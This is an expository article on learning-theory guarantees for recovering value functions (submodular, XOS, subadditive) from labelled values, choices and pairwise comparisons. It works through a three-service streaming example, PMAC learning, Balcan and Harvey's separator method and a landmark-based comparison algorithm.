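# Learnability guarantees for value functions learned from values, choices and comparisons

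## What it means to recover a value function

A value function assigns every option, or every set of options, a number that measures how good it is to someone. Economists also call it a utility function or, for bundles of goods, a valuation function. Machine learning has a similar object called a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. Hardly anyone can write down their own value function, so an analyst has to infer it from the values a person states, the options they pick, or their answers to questions like "which of these two is better?"

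Learning theory studies how much an algorithm can infer from limited data, and it has results for learning from values, choices and comparisons. How much data is enough depends on the purpose. Data that is enough to predict what a person will choose next week may be useless for recovering the numerical values that person assigns to the options.

### Bundles and three streaming services

The ground set is the collection of n items from which subsets, or bundles, are formed. A value function f gives each subset S of the ground set a number f(S). Since n items have 2^n subsets, a complete table for 20 items has 1,048,576 entries, and even one entry can require a lot of computation. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SHAP, a method for explaining machine-learning models, where valuing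 one subset of input features may mean retraining much of the model.

An example with three items shows most of what can go wrong. A viewer is choosing among streaming services. Service A carries shows 1 to 6, B carries shows 5 to 7, and C carries shows 8 and 9. The viewer values a bundle of services at the number of different shows in it. The two right-hand columns below give wrong guesses at those values, which we use later.

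| Bundle | True value | Additive guess (weights 4, 3, 2) | Cubed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| AB | 7 | 7 | 343 |
| AC | 8 | 6 | 512 |
| BC | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| ABC | 9 | 9 | 729 |

On its own, B beats C by three shows to two. But when each is combined with A, AC beats AB by eight shows to seven, because A already carries two of B's three. The simplest kind of value function is additive, meaning that each item has a fixed weight and a bundle is worth the sum of its weights. An additive function would have to give B a larger weight than C for B to beat C, but a smaller one for AC to beat AB. So no additive function can reproduce the viewer's ordering, and therefore none can reproduce the values.

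### Four classes of value function

Without some assumption about f, knowing the values of a million bundles gives no information about the next one. The usual assumptions come as classes of functions:

- An additive function gives each item a weight and adds the weights up.
- A submodular function has diminishing returns: an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) whenever S ⊆ T and i is outside T. The viewer's function is submodular. B adds three shows to nothing and one show to A.
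- An XOS function equals the largest of several additive functions with non-negative weights.
- A subadditive function never gives a union more than the sum of its parts: f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T).

For functions that are zero on the empty set and never decrease as a bundle grows, each class contains the one before it. The least obvious of these inclusions is that submodular functions are XOS. *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard construction, which puts the items in some order and weights each item by the value it adds to those before it. Because of diminishing returns, the weights of the items in any bundle sum to at most the bundle's value, and they sum to exactly that value for bundles at the front of the order. Taking the largest sum over all orders therefore gives f. For the viewer, two orders are enough. The weights are 6, 1 and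 2 with A first, and 4, 3 and 2 with B first. The larger of the two sums for each bundle matches its entry in the column of true values.

The containments are strict. Suppose a traveller can go to a mountain resort, where dining and skiing are worth 2 each, or to the coast, where the beach is worth 3. The traveller's value for a set of amenities is the better of the two totals, so it is XOS. Skiing adds nothing to the beach alone, because the coast is still the better choice, but it adds 1 to the beach and dining together, because the resort is then worth 4 and the coast only 3. Skiing adds more to the larger set, so the function isn't submodular. A function on three items is subadditive but not XOS if every single item and every pair is worth 1 and all three together are worth 2. Any additive function that gives the full set 2 must give some pair at least 4/3, which is more than the pair's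 value of 1.

Economists like these classes because they rule out complementarities, with varying strictness, so that no item becomes more valuable because of what the buyer already has. This assumption is plausible for overlapping streaming catalogues and for skis and snowboards, but it is wrong for skis and ski boots, and none of the guarantees for these classes covers such complementary pairs. Where the assumption fits, a seller who knows customers' valuations can set prices, design bundles and plan stock, and auction designers use the same classes to model bidders. The larger classes add limited difficulty, because an XOS function can approximate any subadditive function to within a factor that grows only like log n. Within the submodular class, curvature, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far a function is from additive.

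### How many examples

The standard set-up assumes that each training example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, unknown to the analyst, and that the test cases come from the same distribution.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the classic way to define success in this set-up when the labels are yes or no. An algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples ("probably"), the rule it outputs errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases ("approximately correct"). Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given ε and δ, whatever the distribution.

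That number depends on the richness of the class of rules, usually measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility* that preferences fit this framework, because a preference is a classifier that labels each pair of options by which one is better. Take the two questions "is B better than C?" and "is AB better than AC?". Under an additive function, both must have the same answer, so additive functions can produce only two of the four answer patterns. Submodular functions can produce all four, including the viewer's yes and no.

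The gap between additive functions and functions that only have to rise as items are added widens quickly with the number of items, n. The comparison rules that come from additive functions have a VC dimension of at most n, so at most 20 for 20 items. Those 20 items form 184,756 bundles of size ten. None of these bundles contains another, so a function that only has to rise as items are added can rank them in any order. If the bundles are split into 92,378 pairs, such functions can produce every possible combination of comparisons across the pairs, so their comparison rules have a VC dimension of at least 92,378.

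If some rule in the class labels every case correctly (the realizable case), the number of examples needed grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) settled this rate by proving an upper bound that matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. If the class may contain no perfect rule (the agnostic case), the goal drops to coming within ε of the best rule in the class, and the number grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Cutting ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes ten times as many examples in the realizable case and a hundred times as many in the agnostic case.

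An analyst who fits an additive function to the viewer's comparisons falls between these cases, because the viewer's answers contain no noise but no rule in the class matches all of them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this combination. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, then about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples suffice, leaving out logarithmic factors and the terms for confidence, and for some classes no algorithm can do better. This bound grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but that helps little with bundles because K can be very large. Twenty items give more than 500 billion pairs of bundles, and two additive rules can disagree on a large share of them. With K that large, the new bound is lower than the old one only when ε is well below 0.1%.

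### What no amount of data can settle

Some uncertainty about a value function remains however many examples the learner sees. If two value functions would generate identical data, no algorithm can use that data to tell them apart. So a kind of data is enough for a goal exactly when any two value functions that generate the same data also agree on the goal. This test comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which develops it for reward functions in sequential decision problems, but it applies to any value function.

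Sets labelled with their values are the richest data. In unlimited amounts they determine f on every bundle that the distribution ever produces. For other bundles, the only information comes from the assumed class, which gives a range of possible values. Suppose the analyst knows that the viewer values A at 6, B at 3, C at 2 and ABC at 9, and assumes subadditivity. AB can be worth at most 6 + 3 = 9, and at least 9 − 2 = 7, because adding C raises the value by at most 2. The same reasoning puts AC between 6 and 8. Černý and colleagues show that limits of this kind are the tightest possible under subadditivity. Assuming XOS would not help here. The larger of two additive functions, one with weights 6, 3, 0 and the other with weights 0, 0, 2, matches all four known values and makes AB worth 9 and AC worth 6. The analyst knows four of the seven values but still can't say which two services to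 buy.

Argmax choices, which record the option someone picked as best from those available, usually carry much less information. A viewer with no budget limit takes ABC every time, and even a million such choices show only that nothing on offer beats ABC. If the viewer is limited to two services and always picks AC, we learn that AC beats AB and BC, but not whether AB beats BC. Skalse and colleagues also find that the behaviour of a perfect optimizer leaves more undetermined than almost any other source they consider. More varied menus help, and if every two-option menu appears, choices are as good as comparisons. Prices help more, because money provides a common scale. In one set-up from Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, a seller quotes a price for a bundle and sees only whether the customer buys, which happens when the price is at most the bundle's value. A viewer who buys AB at 7 and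 refuses it at 7.01 therefore values it at at least 7 but less than 7.01.

Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from the observation that people are much better at comparing than at scoring. But noise-free comparisons determine only an ordering. The cubed guess in the table ranks every pair of bundles the same way as the true values, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two columns.

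Diminishing returns are among the properties lost. In the cubed column, B adds 27 to the empty bundle and 127 to A, and every other item also adds more to a larger bundle. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, prove that whenever a person strictly prefers more to less, some function with increasing returns (a supermodular function, whose negative is submodular) represents that person's ordering. Their theorem also covers preferences that strictly fall as items are added, and reversing such an ordering gives the matching result for diminishing returns. Every ordering in which more is strictly better therefore has both a submodular and a supermodular representation.

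Submodularity rules out none of these orderings, so assuming it does not reduce the 92,378 found above for 20 items. It can help someone who learns from comparisons only if success is defined less strictly.

Noise can make comparisons more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring one option to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. If the viewer's answers follow that model with the true values as scores, the viewer picks AC over AB about 73% of the time and A over B about 95% of the time. With unlimited repetitions, an analyst can recover the differences in value, 1 and 3, from those frequencies. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the viewer instead misreports one answer in ten regardless of the difference in value, the analyst can recover only the order.

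Even under Bradley-Terry, the scores are fixed only up to a constant shift, because adding the same number to every score does not change their differences (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The shift does not affect which option in a list is best, but it can matter a great deal in a task with a variable number of steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, in such tasks, two reward functions that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences but lead to different optimal behaviour. For example, if every step gives a small positive reward, an agent can increase its total by prolonging the task, but subtracting a large enough constant from each step's reward makes it better to finish early.

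### Five things that "recover" can mean

The most direct goal is to get the values approximately right. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, introduced PMAC ("probably mostly approximately correct") learning for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned function g must satisfy g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S) on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the sets that the distribution produces. Ordinary PAC learning is the case α = 1, where the values on those sets must be exactly right. Balcan and Harvey prefer this criterion to average error because a function that is nearly perfect except on a few sets can have the same average error as one that is moderately wrong everywhere. The additive guess in the table does fairly well by the PMAC standard, since it never overstates a value and is within a factor of 1.5 on every bundle. Its worst estimate is for A, which it values at 4 instead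 of 6.

It also ranks AB and AC in the wrong order. Balcan, Vitercik and White use a definition called comparison learning with separation α, which doesn't count such mistakes when the values are close. For two sets S and S′ drawn from the distribution, the probability that f(S′) is at least α times f(S) and the learned rule still ranks S higher must be at most ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ. AC is worth only 8/7 as much as AB, so this mistake doesn't count when α = 1.5.

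A function g that approximates the values of f also usually ranks two sets correctly when their values are far enough apart. If g is within a factor α of f on both S and S′, and f(S′) is more than α times f(S), then g(S) ≤ f(S) < f(S′)/α ≤ g(S′), so g ranks the pair correctly. The approximation fails on each set with probability at most ε, so the comparison fails with probability at most 2ε. Correct comparisons, however, do not guarantee approximate values. The cubed guess gets every comparison right, but its values are between 4 and 81 times too large, and even after the best rescaling it is off by a factor of about 20.

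A marketing department may care only about predicting future choices, so that the learned function's top option matches the person's pick on most new menus. Accuracy then depends on which menus appear. If 90% of menus offer either the three single services or all the bundles, and the other 10% offer the three pairs, the additive guess predicts 90% of the viewer's choices, but it predicts none in a market where everyone buys exactly two services.

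Parameter recovery is more demanding because it means finding the numbers inside the function, such as an item's weight or a person's attitude to risk. An estimate can get the preferences right without recovering these numbers, as an example adapted from Chambers and colleagues shows. Let the k-th estimate of the viewer's value function f be 1 + f/k. Every estimate orders the bundles perfectly, yet as k grows the estimates approach a function that values all bundles at 1, which describes a viewer with no preferences. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the scale is fixed in advance, then under some smoothness assumptions the estimates converge to the truth, even when the person sometimes chooses against their own preference. For options described by d quantities, their bound on the error shrinks like the number of comparisons to the power −1/(2d). With three quantities, halving the bound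 therefore takes 64 times as many comparisons, whereas halving ε in the agnostic case above takes four times as many examples.

The last goal is low regret, where regret is the value lost by acting on the learned function instead of the true one. A viewer who can afford two services and chooses by the additive guess buys AB, gets a value of 7 instead of 8, and so has a regret of 1. The cubed guess gives zero regret because a correct ordering always ranks the best available bundle first.

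That holds only while the outcomes are certain. Suppose a reseller offers the viewer a choice between AB for sure and a coin flip between ABC and C. The coin flip is worth (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 on average, which is less than the 7 that AB is worth. Under the cubed values, the coin flip is worth (729 + 8)/2 = 368.5 and AB is worth 343, so the viewer takes the gamble and loses 1.5 on average, even though the function ranks every pair of bundles correctly. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that in sequential problems, most kinds of data they examine determine the best policy in a fixed environment, but noise-free comparisons do not when chance affects the outcomes.

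## Learning from sets labelled with their values

The data here are bundles labelled with their values, such as packages of goods with customers' stated values, or houses described by their features and labelled with their sale prices. The goal is PMAC learning, which means predicting values to within a factor α of the true value on most new bundles.

The class of all submodular functions is so large that finding one that fits the sample may reveal little about the values of other bundles. Adamczyk, Ueltzen and Vondrák (2026), in *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions*, prove this for non-negative submodular functions, including those that can fall as items are added. They show that if polynomially many bundles (at most some fixed power of n) are drawn uniformly at random, then with high probability the class contains a function whose value on every drawn bundle is at most slightly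 more than half its true average. Because the full class is so large, Balcan and Harvey search a much smaller one, with one weight per item, that still contains a rough approximation to every monotone non-negative submodular function.

### The square root of an additive function

Functions in the smaller class have the form √w(S), where w(S) is the sum of non-negative weights for the items in S. Goemans, Harvey and colleagues, in *Approximating Submodular Functions Everywhere*, show that this class comes within a factor √n of every monotone non-negative submodular function f that is zero on the empty set. That is, some choice of weights satisfies

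√w(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ √n · √w(S) for every bundle S.

The square root is a compromise between two extreme cases. In the first, 100 streaming services all carry the same single show, so every non-empty bundle is worth 1. An additive function that never overstates a value must have weights summing to at most 1, so it values some service at 0.01 or less and is off by a factor of at least 100. In the second, each service carries a different show worth 1, and an additive function is exactly right. In both cases, the square root of some additive function is off by at most a factor of 10. For a bundle S containing |S| services, that square root is √(|S|/100) in the first case and √|S| in the second.

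The general proof is geometric. Each additive function with non-negative weights is a list of n weights, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that never exceed f on any bundle form a convex region. By the ordering construction described earlier for submodular functions, f(S) is the largest total that any point in this region gives to S. Reflecting the region across every axis produces a symmetric body. By John's theorem, the largest ellipsoid inside such a body contains the whole body once it is stretched by √n. The largest total for S within the ellipsoid is therefore between f(S)/√n and f(S). Because the body is symmetric across every axis and its largest ellipsoid is unique, the ellipsoid lines up with the axes. Its largest total for S is then the square root of the sum of the weights of the items in S, where an item's weight is the square of the ellipsoid's half-width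 along that item's axis.

For services A and B alone, the region limits the weights to at most 6 for A, 3 for B and 7 in total. The largest ellipse inside it has half-widths 6 and 3, and squaring these gives weights of 36 and 9. The square root of the summed weights is exactly right for A and for B, but for AB it is √45, or about 6.7, instead of 7.

### From labelled sets to a linear separator

The structural result shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them from random examples. Goemans and colleagues use an intricate algorithm that chooses which sets to evaluate. Balcan and Harvey's method is simpler and works with whatever examples arrive. They square the inequality above and treat its two halves as a classification problem:

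1. Pool the items from all training sets with value zero, and fix the weights of those items at zero. For a monotone non-negative submodular function, the pool itself must be worth zero.
2. Write each remaining training set S as a list of n ones and zeros showing which items it contains, then flip a fair coin. On heads, append f(S)² to the list and label the resulting point positive. On tails, append (n + 1)·f(S)² and label it negative.
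3. Use linear programming to find weights w and a positive number z that separate the two kinds of point, so that w(S) minus z times the appended number is above zero at every positive point and below zero at every negative one.
4. Output the function g(S) = √( w(S) / ((n + 1)z) ).

Step 3 always has a solution, which we get by multiplying the weights from the structural result by n + ½ and setting z = 1. The original weights of the items in S add up to at least f(S)²/n and at most f(S)², so the new total is more than f(S)² and less than (n + 1)·f(S)².

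If the separator would correctly classify both possible points for a new bundle S with a non-zero value, then w(S) lies between z·f(S)² and (n + 1)z·f(S)². Dividing by (n + 1)z and taking square roots gives g(S) < f(S) < √(n + 1)·g(S), which is the required approximation. The algorithm uses coin flips because the standard theory of linear separators assumes independent examples, and two points made from the same bundle would not be independent.

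For the viewer with three streaming services, the bundle AC is worth 8. It becomes either the positive point (1, 0, 1, 64) or the negative point (1, 0, 1, 256). Weights of 60 for A, 20 for B and 8 for C, with z = 1, give AC a total of 68, which is on the correct side in both cases. The same weights work for every bundle:

| Bundle | True value f | f² | w(S) | 3f² | Output √(w(S)/4) | f ÷ output |
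|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 36 | 60 | 108 | 3.87 | 1.55 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| AB | 7 | 49 | 80 | 147 | 4.47 | 1.57 |
| AC | 8 | 64 | 68 | 192 | 4.12 | 1.94 |
| BC | 5 | 25 | 28 | 75 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| ABC | 9 | 81 | 88 | 243 | 4.69 | 1.92 |

In every row, w(S) lies between f² and 3f², and this upper bound is tighter than the 4f² that the algorithm requires when n = 3. The output is always between half the true value and the true value.

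It wrongly ranks AB above AC. Any weights that corrected this pair would get another pair wrong. Taking a square root preserves the order of the totals, so √w(S) ranks bundles as the additive function w(S) does, and no additive function reproduces this viewer's ordering.

### The guarantee and its limits

Balcan and Harvey prove that, given (48n/ε)·log(9n/(δε)) examples, the algorithm achieves a factor of √(n + 1) on all but a fraction ε of the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithms of n and 1/ε, the number of examples is (n/ε)·log(1/δ). It depends on n and ε as expected in the realizable case of PAC learning, because linear separators with n + 1 coordinates have a VC dimension of n + 1. Bundles worth zero need a separate argument: the pool in step 1 can grow at most n times, so after enough examples it contains nearly all the worthless bundles in the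 distribution.

With 100 items, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 581,000 examples. Cutting ε to 1% raises that to about 6.9 million. Both figures are far smaller than the number of possible bundles, 2^100, and they are worst-case figures, so a real problem may need far fewer examples.

The approximation factor is the weak part of the result. At n = 100 it is √101, or about 10, so a bundle with a learned value of 10 could be worth anything from 10 to 100. A seller who priced bundles at their learned values would rarely ask too much but might collect only a tenth of what customers would pay. The guarantee also ensures a correct ranking only for bundles whose values differ by more than a factor of 10.

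More data does not improve that factor. Extra examples reduce ε and δ, which describe how often the approximation fails, but α depends on how far f is from the nearest function of the form √w(S). For example, suppose all seven values of the viewer's function are known and some weights satisfy f(S)² ≤ w(S) ≤ r·f(S)² on every bundle. Then B's weight is at most 9r and C's is at most 4r, but their sum must be at least 25. So r is at least 25/13, and the approximation is off by a factor of at least √(25/13), or about 1.39, on some bundle. The algorithm also doesn't look for the best weights, but accepts any that separate the training points.

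When bundles are small, adding up the values of single items gives a better approximation. Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes (2013), in *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions*, show that this sum overstates the value of a bundle S by at most a factor of |S|, the number of items in it. They run the same reduction with f in place of f² and get a factor of |S| + 1. If there are 100 items but every bundle contains two, the factor is 3 instead of about 10, and it remains smaller for bundles of up to nine items.

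Balcan and Harvey prove that with polynomially many examples, no algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than the cube root of n for every distribution, although far better factors are possible when items enter bundles independently. In *Sketching Valuation Functions* (2011), Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues show that if polynomially many bits are enough to describe each function in a class to within a factor α, then the class is PMAC-learnable to within α, given unlimited computing time. The intuition is that there are relatively few short descriptions, so one that fits many random examples is unlikely to do so by luck.

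The viewer is an easy case by this standard. The number of different shows in a bundle is a coverage function, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that coverage functions have short descriptions of any desired accuracy. The factor of √n therefore comes from assuming only diminishing returns. An analyst who knows that values come from overlapping catalogues can in principle do much better, although this result does not come with an efficient learning algorithm.

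### XOS and subadditive functions

The ellipsoid argument uses diminishing returns only to show that f(S) is the largest total that any additive function lying below f gives to S. Every XOS function also has this property. Balcan and colleagues, in *Learning Valuation Functions*, use this to extend the algorithm to XOS functions, with a factor of about √n and roughly n/ε examples, again leaving out logarithms. For subadditive functions, the XOS approximation mentioned earlier multiplies the factor by about log n, giving about √n·log n. The algorithm needs only a larger multiplier for the negative points. For 100 items, the factor rises from about 10 to about 46, using the natural logarithm and ignoring constants.

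For XOS functions, a factor of √n is close to the best possible. Balcan and colleagues construct a list of bundles, longer than any fixed power of n, in which each bundle has about √n items and any two share at most about log n. An unknown subset of these bundles are favourites, and the value of a set is its largest overlap with any favourite. A favourite is worth about √n, and any other bundle on the list is worth at most about log n. If the favourites are chosen at random, the learner gets no useful information from the bundles in the sample about the others on the list.

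That construction needs a huge number of favourites. If f is the largest of only R additive functions, a variant of the algorithm does better. It averages the L-th powers of the R totals instead of squaring. This average is at most f(S)^L and at least f(S)^L/R, so its L-th root is within a factor R^(1/L) of f(S). Multiplying out the powers gives one weight to each group of up to L items, so the same separator method works with groups in place of single items.

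The viewer's function needs only the two additive functions found earlier, with weights 6, 1, 2 and 4, 3, 2, so L = 2 and the factor is about √2. The squares of the two totals sum to 100 for AC and 98 for AB, and these sums rank all seven bundles correctly, which √w(S) cannot do. The algorithm might still return a different separator that ranks them wrongly. This approach also needs more data, because the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups of items. A hundred items form 5,050 groups of one or two items and 166,750 groups of up to three.

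These guarantees also depend on allowing errors on a few bundles. Badanidiyuru and colleagues study deterministic algorithms that choose which bundles to evaluate and must approximate a subadditive function on every bundle. With polynomially many evaluations, no such algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than n. For submodular functions, Goemans and colleagues achieve a better factor, about √n·log n, on every bundle.

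### Noise

Real values rarely follow diminishing returns exactly. Balcan and Harvey show that the method still works if f is always between g and β·g for some monotone non-negative submodular function g and a known β. The algorithm needs the same number of examples, but the approximation factor rises to β√(n + 1). If a few complementary items push some values up to 20% above a submodular function, the factor for 100 items rises from about 10 to about 12.

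Balcan and Harvey also allow f to be arbitrarily far from submodular on a fraction η of the distribution. The learned function may then fail on a fraction ε + η. The number of examples needed remains reasonable, growing with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, as in agnostic PAC learning, but they have no efficient algorithm for this case. Step 3 may no longer have a solution, and finding the separator with the fewest mistakes, even approximately, is NP-hard.

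Neither result deals well with ordinary survey error. If people's answers are off by a few dollars, the error is proportionally small for an expensive bundle but can be large for a cheap one. False zeros are especially harmful. If someone answers 0 for a bundle worth $1, step 1 fixes the weights of all its items at zero. The first noise result excludes such answers by requiring f and g to be zero on the same sets.

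Balcan and colleagues show that many of these bounds also hold with less precise data, when the learner sees only whether a customer buys at a quoted price.

### Multiplicative or additive error

The alternative to a multiplicative factor is average additive error, the mean of |g(S) − f(S)| over the distribution. The better measure depends on how the analyst will use the values.

Multiplicative error suits values that span several orders of magnitude. If bundles are worth between $1 and $1,000, an average error of $10 is only 1% of the range, but the estimates for the least valuable bundles could be useless. A multiplicative guarantee applies at every scale, as Balcan and Harvey point out, provided the bundles of interest make up a large enough share of the distribution.

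A multiplicative guarantee also combines well with optimization algorithms whose own guarantees are relative. Suppose f is a cost and g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S) on every set. Let X be the set that minimizes g and Y the set that minimizes f. Then f(X) ≤ α·g(X) ≤ α·g(Y) ≤ α·f(Y), so the cost of X is at most α times the minimum. Iyer and colleagues use this argument to minimize submodular costs under constraints. The argument doesn't carry over to PMAC learning, because the approximation can fail on a few sets and X may be one of them. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes functions that are learnable in the multiplicative or the additive sense but impossible to optimize well from samples.

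Additive error is the better target when the analyst needs differences between values. The SHAP method, for example, credits an input feature according to how much it adds to sets of other features. In the table, adding C to AB raises the true value by 2, from 7 to 9, but raises the output only from 4.47 to 4.69. Both outputs are within a factor of 2 of the true values, yet their difference is about nine times too small. If each output were within 0.1 of the true value, the difference would be within 0.2 of the true difference.

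Černý and colleagues aim for small additive error when the analyst can obtain only a few evaluations. Their method chooses the sets whose values would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, using prior knowledge about which functions are likely. In the earlier example, where the analyst knows the values of A, B, C and ABC and assumes subadditivity, the value of each pair is uncertain by 2, for a total of 6. Learning the value of any one pair reduces the total to 4. The computation grows exponentially with the number of items, so this approach suits small problems where evaluations are much harder to obtain than computing time.

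## Learning from comparisons of two sets

A customer who cannot say exactly what a bundle is worth can often say which of two bundles is better. Balcan and colleagues study how much a learner can infer from such answers in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*. The learner draws bundles at random and can ask the customer to compare any two of them. The paper assumes that every answer is correct. The goal is comparison learning with separation α, which means the learned rule must be right on most pairs of new bundles whose values differ by at least a factor α.

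The method for labelled values cannot be applied directly to comparisons, because it builds its training points from the squares of those values. Balcan and colleagues replace the missing values with a sorted list of reference bundles, called landmarks. A customer may be unable to say whether a bundle is worth more than $50, but can say whether it is better than a particular landmark.

### The landmark algorithm

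1. Draw m = (2/ε)·log(1/(εδ)) bundles at random as landmarks, and sort them from worst to best by asking for comparisons.
2. Draw a much larger training sample, and use comparisons to find where each training bundle falls among the landmarks.
3. For every pair of landmarks, a lower one L and a higher one H, look for item weights and a threshold that separate the training bundles. Bundles no better than L must have totals below the threshold, and bundles at least as good as H must have totals above it. Ignore the bundles in between.
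4. Keep the pair if its separator makes no mistakes on the training sample.
5. Discard any kept pair that has another kept pair inside it. For example, if the second and fifth landmarks form a kept pair, discard the pair formed by the first and sixth.
6. To compare two new bundles, look for a remaining separator that puts one below its threshold and the other above. Predict that the one above is better.

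Step 3 relies on the structural result for monotone submodular functions, which guarantees that items can be given weights such that √w(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ √n·√w(S) for every bundle S, where w(S) is the bundle's total weight. If f(H) > √n·f(L), a bundle worth at most f(L) has a total weight of at most f(L)², while a bundle worth at least f(H) has a total weight of at least f(H)²/n, which is larger. Any threshold between f(L)² and f(H)²/n therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

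The learner cannot tell which landmarks are that far apart, because the answer "H is better than L" is the same whether H is worth 1% more or 50 times more. The algorithm therefore tries every pair. If the landmarks are at least √n apart, a separator must exist, and if they are closer, one might not exist. The learner doesn't need to know which case applies, because a separator that makes no mistakes on a large random sample will also make few on new bundles of the same kind.

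Step 5 is needed because step 3 puts no constraint on the bundles between the two landmarks. In the streaming example, C could be the lower landmark and ABC the higher one. Weights of 1 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, with a threshold of 4, put C below and ABC above, so this pair passes step 4. But the same weights give AC a total of 2, below the threshold, and B a total of 5, above it. This separator would rank B over AC, even though B is worth 3 and AC is worth 8. Step 5 instead keeps a pair of landmarks that lies between B and AC, which gives better information.

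The algorithm can also rank bundles correctly when no single set of weights can. Suppose all seven of the viewer's bundles serve both as landmarks and as training bundles, and their true order is C, B, BC, A, AB, AC, ABC. For five of the six neighbouring pairs, weights of 6, 3 and 2 work if the learner chooses the right threshold. They fail for AB and AC because they give AB a total of 9 and AC only 8. For that pair, weights of 6, 1 and 3 with a threshold of 8 put AC and ABC above and the other five bundles below. Step 5 then discards everything except the six neighbouring pairs, and the remaining separators rank all seven bundles correctly. The learner has already seen all seven bundles, but the example shows the benefit of using different weights in different parts of the ordering.

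The disadvantage is that the output is a rule for comparing two bundles, not a value function. When two separators disagree about a pair, or no separator splits it, the prediction depends on which bundle the user enters first. The predictions also may not be transitive. The algorithm for labelled values produces a formula that an analyst can try to maximize, but an analyst with only a comparison rule would need something like a tournament among bundles.

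### Why the predictions are usually right

For monotone submodular functions, Balcan and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves a separation of √n with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of sampled bundles grows as n/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same proof works for any class in which every function is within a factor α of a power of an additive function on every bundle, so it also covers XOS and monotone subadditive functions, with about the same factors as learning from values.

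The proof begins by showing that suitable landmarks lie between most pairs of well-separated bundles. It divides the range of values into 1/ε bands, each containing a fraction ε of the distribution. If ε is 10%, there are ten bands, and the chance that 106 random landmarks miss any of them is about 1 in 7,000. When the values of two new bundles differ by more than a factor α, the values of the landmarks in the bands just inside them usually do too. Exceptions arise only when the two bands are close to the point where the ratio crosses α. On a grid of all pairs of bands, that boundary is a staircase passing through a number of cells proportional to 1/ε. The grid has 1/ε² cells, so the exceptions make up a share of pairs proportional to ε.

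It remains to show that the separators rarely give wrong answers. Suppose S′ is worth more than α times as much as S, but some separator puts S above its threshold and S′ below. If both bundles lie strictly between that separator's landmarks, it could easily be wrong, because it wasn't trained on bundles in that range. But there is usually a narrower pair of landmarks between S and S′ whose values differ by more than a factor of α. That pair must have passed step 4, so step 5 has already discarded the wider one. In every other case, either S is no better than the lower landmark or S′ is at least as good as the higher one, so the separator has misplaced a bundle of a kind it was trained on. Linear separators have a low VC dimension, so a large enough sample makes such mistakes rare.

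### How much more data comparisons need

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula in step 1 gives about 106 landmarks. They form 5,565 pairs, and the learner has to look for a separator for each pair.

With 100 items, the guarantee does not cover pairs whose values are within a factor of 10. How much this matters depends on the distribution. If values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 to $1,000, about 44% of random pairs differ by more than a factor of 10. But if each item is worth $1 and is included in a bundle independently with probability 1/2, nearly all bundles are worth between $35 and $65. Almost no pair then differs by a factor of 10, so a rule that guessed at random would meet the guarantee.

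Learning from values has almost the same limitation, since Balcan and Harvey's algorithm ensures a correct ranking only for bundles whose values differ by more than a factor of √(n + 1). Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about the cube root of n for comparisons, which nearly matches the one for values. So replacing values with comparisons essentially does not increase the separation factor.

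The known bounds on the number of examples are much further apart, growing like n/ε for values and n/ε³ for comparisons. The two extra factors of 1/ε come from the number of landmark pairs. Each pair may contribute its own errors, so the proof limits each separator to an error rate of ε/m², which takes about n·m²/ε training bundles. Since m is roughly 1/ε, the total is n/ε³.

For 100 items, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 131 million bundles, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding figure for labelled values is about 12,000, or the earlier 581,000 with the constant included. Cutting ε to 1% raises the two figures without constants to about 450 billion and 144,000. The customer would also have to answer up to seven questions about each bundle to place it among 106 landmarks. These are worst-case bounds, but no one could collect nearly that much data from people.

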